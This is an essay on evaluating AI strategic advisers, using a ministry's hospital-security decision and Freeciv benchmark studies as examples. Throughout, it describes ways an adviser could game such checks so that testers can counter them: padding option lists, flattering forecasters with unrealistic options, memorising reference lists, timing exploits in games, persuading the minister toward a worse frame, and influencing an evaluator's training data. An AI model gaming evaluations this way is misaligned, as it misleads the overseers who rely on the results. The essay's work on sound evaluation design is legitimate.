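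improvement = best chance on the combined list − best chance on the staff's list

If the forecasters are accurate, this is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. The AI's list would score zero if the staff had thought of the central team too. The check measures what the AI adds to one group of people, so the same AI will look better next to a weaker group. Asking a second group of staff for options is also worthwhile. If their best option has a 55% chance, the AI's best option is only 5 points better than what a few more people suggested.

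Forecast errors inflate the highest estimate more as the lists get longer. Suppose the staff propose only grants, the AI adds nine equally good options, and the forecasters' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 55%, so the AI will appear to have added 15 points when it has added nothing. An adviser can exploit this by padding its list. The ministry can have one panel pick the winner and a second panel make new estimates for the winner and the best staff option. If the two panels' errors are unrelated, the false improvement disappears on average. Limiting each list to ten options also helps.

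An adviser can also write its options to please the forecasters. A central team of 500 specialists who can start next month sounds excellent, but the ministry may be unable to recruit them. When researchers carried out AI-generated research ideas, some proposals that had impressed reviewers turned out to depend on similarly unrealistic promises. The ministry could require every option to state its cost, staffing and start date, and ask a hospital manager to remove the impossible ones.

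The check can't detect a good option that neither list contains. It also fails if the forecasters misjudge an unusual option. If they give the central team a 35% chance, the measured improvement is zero, the ministry pays grants, and nobody finds out that the forecasters were wrong.

Nobody seems to have run the full version on a real strategic decision, using forecasts instead of ratings. The product experiment by Terwiesch and his colleagues came fairly close, since it counted how many of the 40 best ideas came from AI, but its judges were consumers saying what they might buy.

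### Whether AI systems can judge the options

Human panels are slow and expensive, so the ministry will be tempted to use AI forecasters as judges. It should choose them by their record rather than use as many as possible. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best AI systems almost matched the professional forecasters, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08 against them.

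These judges have to make conditional forecasts, so a good record on ordinary questions may not be enough. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on such forecasts in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The people he spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters, and they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a new test that should measure this better within months.

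The Forecasting Research Institute already collects such forecasts for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of catastrophic risks. Several AI models forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. As with the ministry's three forecasts, most of these can never be scored.

The newer results come from Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technologies, form alliances and fight wars. A tester can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on to see what difference it makes.

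*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them to forecast later turns. In two small pilots, it also changed the saved game, either by giving one civilisation 500 gold or by switching its government to a republic. All nine models in the comparison made better forecasts of the changed game when told about the change, so they could at least use that information.

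Claude Opus 4.5 still forecast poorly with the switch to a republic. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with a meaningless condition added, but it rose to 0.360 with the switch, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues call these pilots demonstrations, and the 0.360 comes from one model and one kind of change.

A larger study followed in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, generated 475 Freeciv worlds and tested eleven models on eleven kinds of change, such as destroying cities or making a rival more aggressive. They continued each saved game with and without the change, and compared the real effect with the one the model predicted. Their measure, which they call capture, is

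capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

Capture is 1 for a perfect set of predictions and 0 for predicting no effect every time. If a change adds 10 units to an army and the model predicts 25, capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, from −0.65 up to −0.08 for Claude Opus 5. They would have done better by predicting that nothing would happen. Most of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, and the best was right 65% of the time, but they tended to exaggerate its size. They reacted about as strongly to trivial changes as to real ones. Li and colleagues estimate that, because replays vary randomly, even someone with complete knowledge of the game's state would score only about 0.39, but this variation can't explain scores below zero.

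The models may mostly have lacked knowledge of this world. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone and 0.13 when it had calculation tools and a manual containing the game's rules and describing patterns from 447 other worlds. The ministry could likewise give its AI judges evidence on how earlier grants and central teams turned out.

Neither Freeciv study tested people on the same conditional questions, so people might do just as badly. Effects in a game may also be harder or easier to predict than effects in a health service. If the pattern carries over, AI judges will overestimate how much each new option would change, and so how much an AI adviser's list improves on the staff's. A second panel of similar AI judges would make the same mistake.

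### Comparing with a reference list

The ministry could avoid forecasts by measuring coverage, as the Oklahoma researchers did with the parking problem. It would pool options from perhaps 20 hospital security experts and count how many of the good options appear on the AI's list.

Comparing an adviser's options with the experts' list works well for finding out whether the adviser overlooks standard options, but it can penalise a new one. If the list has 25 good options and the central team isn't among them, an adviser who suggests it might get no credit.

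| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options matching the experts' list | 15 | 14 |
| Proposes the central team, which is better than all 25 | No | Yes |
| Coverage | 60% | 56% |
| Coverage after the ministry adds the central team to the list | 58% | 58% |

B is more useful but gets the lower score. Adding the central team to the list only produces a tie, because coverage counts every option equally. Weighting options by their ratings would put B ahead if the raters recognise how good the central team is. Whoever compares the lists might also treat the central team as a version of "hire more technicians", which the experts did name, and so miss what is new about it.

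Two groups of experts can roughly estimate how many good options the reference list is missing. Suppose the first group names 20 good options and the second names 15, with ten in common. The second group found half of the first group's options, so its 15 may be about half of all the good options, which suggests a total of 30. The combined list has 25, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if experts with the same training overlook the same options, as they probably do.

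The ministry can also test the AI's suggested objectives by whether the minister recognises them as their own. It can use Bond and his colleagues' procedure, with the AI's suggestions as the master list, and count the objectives that the minister ticks but had left out of their own list. Because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements, the master list should also include some objectives that nobody in the minister's position is likely to hold. If the minister ticks eight of the AI's ten suggestions but also six of ten false ones, the eight ticks are weak evidence that the minister holds those objectives.

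Reference lists are easy to game. An adviser that has seen the list, or was trained on earlier ones, can repeat it without being able to find options itself. It can also match most of the experts' list by submitting 500 options, which the ministry can discourage by setting a limit or also counting the poor ones. Recognition tests give credit for platitudes such as "keep patients safe" and for splitting one objective into five. To counter this, the ministry could ask the minister what they would give up to achieve each objective. Asking again a week later, with the AI's text out of sight, would also help show whether the minister really holds the objective or only liked the wording.

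Coverage of the questions experts already ask is almost the wrong measure of the ability to notice neglected ones. The conditional trees project instead searched for existing versions of its new questions. This search shows whether a question is new, but not whether its answer is worth having.

Researchers have run these checks carefully with people but only loosely with AI, as when Terwiesch and his colleagues measured how close GPT-4o's product ideas came to the students'. Apparently no one has published a test of how many AI-suggested objectives decision-makers recognise as their own.

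### Solving past cases

A tester can check how well an AI system invents options by using past problems for which people eventually found a better solution. Suppose another country gave its hospitals grants for three years before discovering that a central team worked much better. The tester gives the system the documents available before that discovery, asks for ten options, and checks whether a central team is among them. Over 40 such cases, the system might find the later solution in 14, or 35%.

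The obvious danger is leakage, meaning that the system knows what happened because it read about it in training. Restricting what the system can look up does not solve this. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 1,417 forecasting questions about late 2025 and let them search only a frozen collection of more than 15 million web documents. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, still appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were asked, so the paper compared only models whose training data ended before October 2025.

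That solution suits recent events, but strategic decisions take years to show results. By the time anyone knows which option was best, the models in use will have been trained on accounts of it. *SocietyBench* (2026) instead replaces every name and shifts every date in the record of five real events, while keeping the order of events and their causes. This should stop a model from recalling the answer. A famous case may still be recognisable from its structure, though, and changing the details could remove facts that the best option depended on, such as a country's employment law.

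Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) suggests testing scenario-planning methods on models whose knowledge stops at a historical date. This would be a real version of Felin's imaginary model from 1633 and prevent leakage. Forethought says people have tried this even for dates long ago, but that the details can cause problems. Much less text also survives from older periods, so a model limited to one would probably be weaker than the adviser the ministry wants to test.

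An easy precaution is to run each case again without the documents. If a system proposes a central team in 35% of cases with them and 33% without, the documents had almost no effect on that proposal. The system either memorized the answer or proposes central teams regardless of the case.

Hindsight also affects the graders. Once they know that a central team worked, they may think any competent adviser should have proposed one. Liptay and colleagues faced the same problem when they asked human experts to look for serious reasoning errors in forecasts. They first built a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.119, more accurate than the best single system, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 0.130. The experts then examined 130 of the Opus system's forecasts, including those that did worst compared with the better forecaster's. Neither forecaster knew the outcome, so a large gap between them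 suggests a mistake that the Opus system could have avoided.

The experts found serious errors on 24 of the 130 questions. On one of these, the Opus system gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would hold a national strike, while the better forecaster gave 30%. The system had treated a union leader's threat as a commitment when it was probably a bargaining tactic, and no national strike took place. This method reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because the experts could still know the outcomes. Choosing questions on which one forecaster did much better also selects for questions on which it was lucky.

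A similar check could work for options. The tester would mix the option that later succeeded with others from the time, and show them to experts who have the old documents but don't know the case. If these experts don't rate the successful option highly, the adviser can hardly be blamed for missing it.

A miss can also mean that the documents lacked the necessary clue. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus system eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether information was missing, the question was too hard, or something unlikely had happened.

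An adviser can do well on past cases by giving generic answers such as "Run it centrally", which will match the later solution in many of them. The tester therefore needs to limit the number of options an adviser can offer and require enough detail to act on. Obscure cases are better because developers may train their systems on well-known business and policy cases, and because an adviser is less likely to know already how an obscure case turned out.

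Even with these precautions, the check gives no credit for an option better than the one people actually found. It also tends to use cases with a known success, because people rarely write about cases where every option was mediocre. Including such cases would show whether the adviser claims to have found a breakthrough when none was available.

### Playing an option out in a game

In a game, the tester can play a new option and see what it does, without waiting years or relying on anyone's opinion. Lee and colleagues chose the changes in their Freeciv pilots themselves, so those pilots tested only forecasts. Li and colleagues tested plans that AI systems had written.

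The researchers took saved positions from 36 games in which an AI model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played a civilisation and had written a plan. For each plan, the model then wrote five more, one by reviewing the original without advice and four by revising it with advice from a different model each time, including a second copy of itself. The researchers played each of the six plans four times for 20 turns.

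They then measured almost the same thing as the improvement in the ministry's blind comparison. They chose the best plan using two of the four plays and scored it on the other two, so that a lucky result could not count twice. Then they swapped the pairs and averaged the two scores. Choosing from all six plans instead of only the original and the self-reviewed one raised the score by 2.36 points (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 4.19). For scale, the civilisations in the two games that Li and colleagues describe in detail started with 148 and 161 points.

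Some of this improvement must come from having six plans instead of two. A fairer comparison would have added four more self-reviewed plans to the smaller group. The original plans also came from an AI, so the result is about what AI adds to another AI's list of plans, not to a person's.

The average effect of each adviser was less clear:

| Adviser | Skill on ordinary forecasts, as a share of the maximum | Average gain over self-review | 95% confidence interval |
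| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

Of the four models, the best at ordinary forecasting gave the least useful advice. With so few models and such wide intervals, this is only a hint that the two abilities differ. The models produced useful plans but could not reliably pick them out. When Li and colleagues chose plans using a model's forecasts instead of trial plays, the gain was not statistically significant for any of the four.

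In one game, Claude Opus 5 gave advice that helped a lot but made a forecast that would have scored very badly. The player had written off two undefended cities as certain to fall. Opus pointed out that the player had confused the chance of losing a city if the enemy attacked with the chance of an attack. It recommended more defenders, including in a third city that it thought was in the most immediate danger. After 20 turns, the revised plan averaged 124 points and kept about four cities, while the original averaged 102 and kept about two. But Opus had forecast a score of about 155 for the original plan, with an 80% range of 132 to 174, and the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

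In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted that the player was unlikely to lose any cities, but still recommended higher taxes and stronger walls. The player followed this advice, did less research, and scored 8 points less than under the original plan. Li and colleagues picked both games afterwards as illustrations. Twenty turns may also be too few to judge a precaution fairly, since walls help only if there is an attack, which could come later.

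An adviser can exploit a fixed time limit, for instance by running down defences just before the final score, and it can exploit predictable opponents. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against Freeciv's rule-based opponents may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like ones. Testers can make these exploits harder by varying the length of the game without announcing it and by using several kinds of opponent.

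A more basic limit is that players can use only the moves the programmers provided. An adviser can discover an unexpected combination of taxes, treaties and troops, but it can't do anything like the ambassador who won an agreement by visiting every member of parliament, unless the programmers included such a move. Freeciv therefore tests invention only within fixed rules. It can't test whether an adviser would find options that change what people thought the rules were, as many of the best strategic options do.

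Games could also test whether a system notices neglected questions, though these studies did not. Li and colleagues hid facts such as how often disasters strike, but then asked the models about each one. A tester could instead let an adviser ask five questions of its own, answer them from the saved game, and let the adviser revise its plan. The improvement in score would measure how much the questions helped the decision, which is more useful than knowing how far they shifted a forecast.

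### Forecasting a later grade

In ten years, people will know which attacks came and how other countries coped. One proposal tries to use that knowledge now. An adviser writes a strategy, the ministry commits to having the most trusted AI evaluator of 2036 grade it from 0 to 100, and forecasters predict the grade today. The ministry can then compare strategies by their predicted grades before choosing one. If it scores forecasters on the squared difference between their prediction and the grade, they do best by reporting the average grade they expect.

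A grade can cover things that a forecast of the 10% target leaves out, such as a new option or a better statement of the problem. The evaluator can also allow for luck by asking what a good adviser could have known in 2026. If grading is expensive, the ministry could collect forecasts for 200 strategies and have the evaluator grade ten at random. The forecasters wouldn't know which ten, so they would have a reason to take all 200 seriously.

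Nobody appears to have run this check on strategies, but forecasting a later judgement is an older idea. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes many questions for a future "resolution council" to settle, such as what share of GDP will go to salaries in 2050. But the list also notes that the council might know no more than the forecasters did about how much extinction risk would come from much larger AI training runs.

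The evaluator of 2036 would have the same trouble with any strategy the ministry had not adopted. A very capable evaluator could learn something from similar countries that chose differently, but would still have to guess at the rest.

Forecasters also get credit for predicting the evaluator's grade, even when it is wrong. Suppose a conventional strategy deserves 60 and an unusual one deserves 80, but the evaluator prefers conventional plans and gives the conventional strategy 70 and the unusual one 50. A forecaster who predicts those grades gets a perfect score, and the ministry chooses the worse strategy.

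Advisers will learn those preferences too, and write strategies in the style that evaluators rate highly. An adviser and an evaluator from the same company may share preferences and blind spots from the start. The adviser's words could even enter the evaluator's training data, which would break Della Penna's rule that no adviser should influence the evidence used to grade its advice. The ministry could name several possible evaluators from different organisations and choose among them at random in 2036.

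The forecast of the grade is available immediately, but nobody will know for ten years whether such forecasts are accurate. Old strategies could provide an earlier test. Forecasters could see only a 2016 strategy and documents from that year, then predict the grade that a panel gives it today. Leakage would again be a problem with AI forecasters, so the test would work best with people who don't know the case, or with models whose knowledge ends in 2016.

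### Why frames are the hardest to check

The first four checks work better for options than for frames, because each of them needs somebody to fix the measure of success first. Suppose the AI adviser proposes backup systems. They don't fix any flaws, so the forecasters give them the same 20% chance of meeting the repair target as no action. The blind comparison then reports an improvement of

20% − 40%, which counts as zero because the ministry would stay with grants.

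If the ministry had asked about days of lost care instead, the same option would have beaten grants. Using the better frame therefore improves the result on this check only after the ministry has adopted that frame.

The other checks have versions of the same problem. If the experts all see the problem as slow installation, their reference list will consist of ways to speed it up. A past case can show that one option met a target better than another, but not whether the target was right. In Freeciv, the rules define the score, so an adviser who thinks a civilisation should aim for something else loses points. A later evaluator could grade the frame directly, but would use its own view of what matters, which the ministry may not share, now or in 2036.

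The closest thing to a direct check on a frame is to ask the minister which of two statements of the problem is right. But a persuasive adviser can lead the minister to choose the worse one. The ministry can reduce this risk by having a different adviser argue for each frame and by asking the minister again a month later. It should also ask patients and hospital staff, because their goals count too.

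The ministry can also ask forecasters about several outcomes instead of one. If they had estimated each option's effect on the repair target, days of lost care and thefts of patient records, backup systems would have looked poor on the repair target but very good on days of lost care. That result should prompt the ministry to reconsider its target. Somebody still has to choose the outcomes, and the forecasters won't assess any that are left out.
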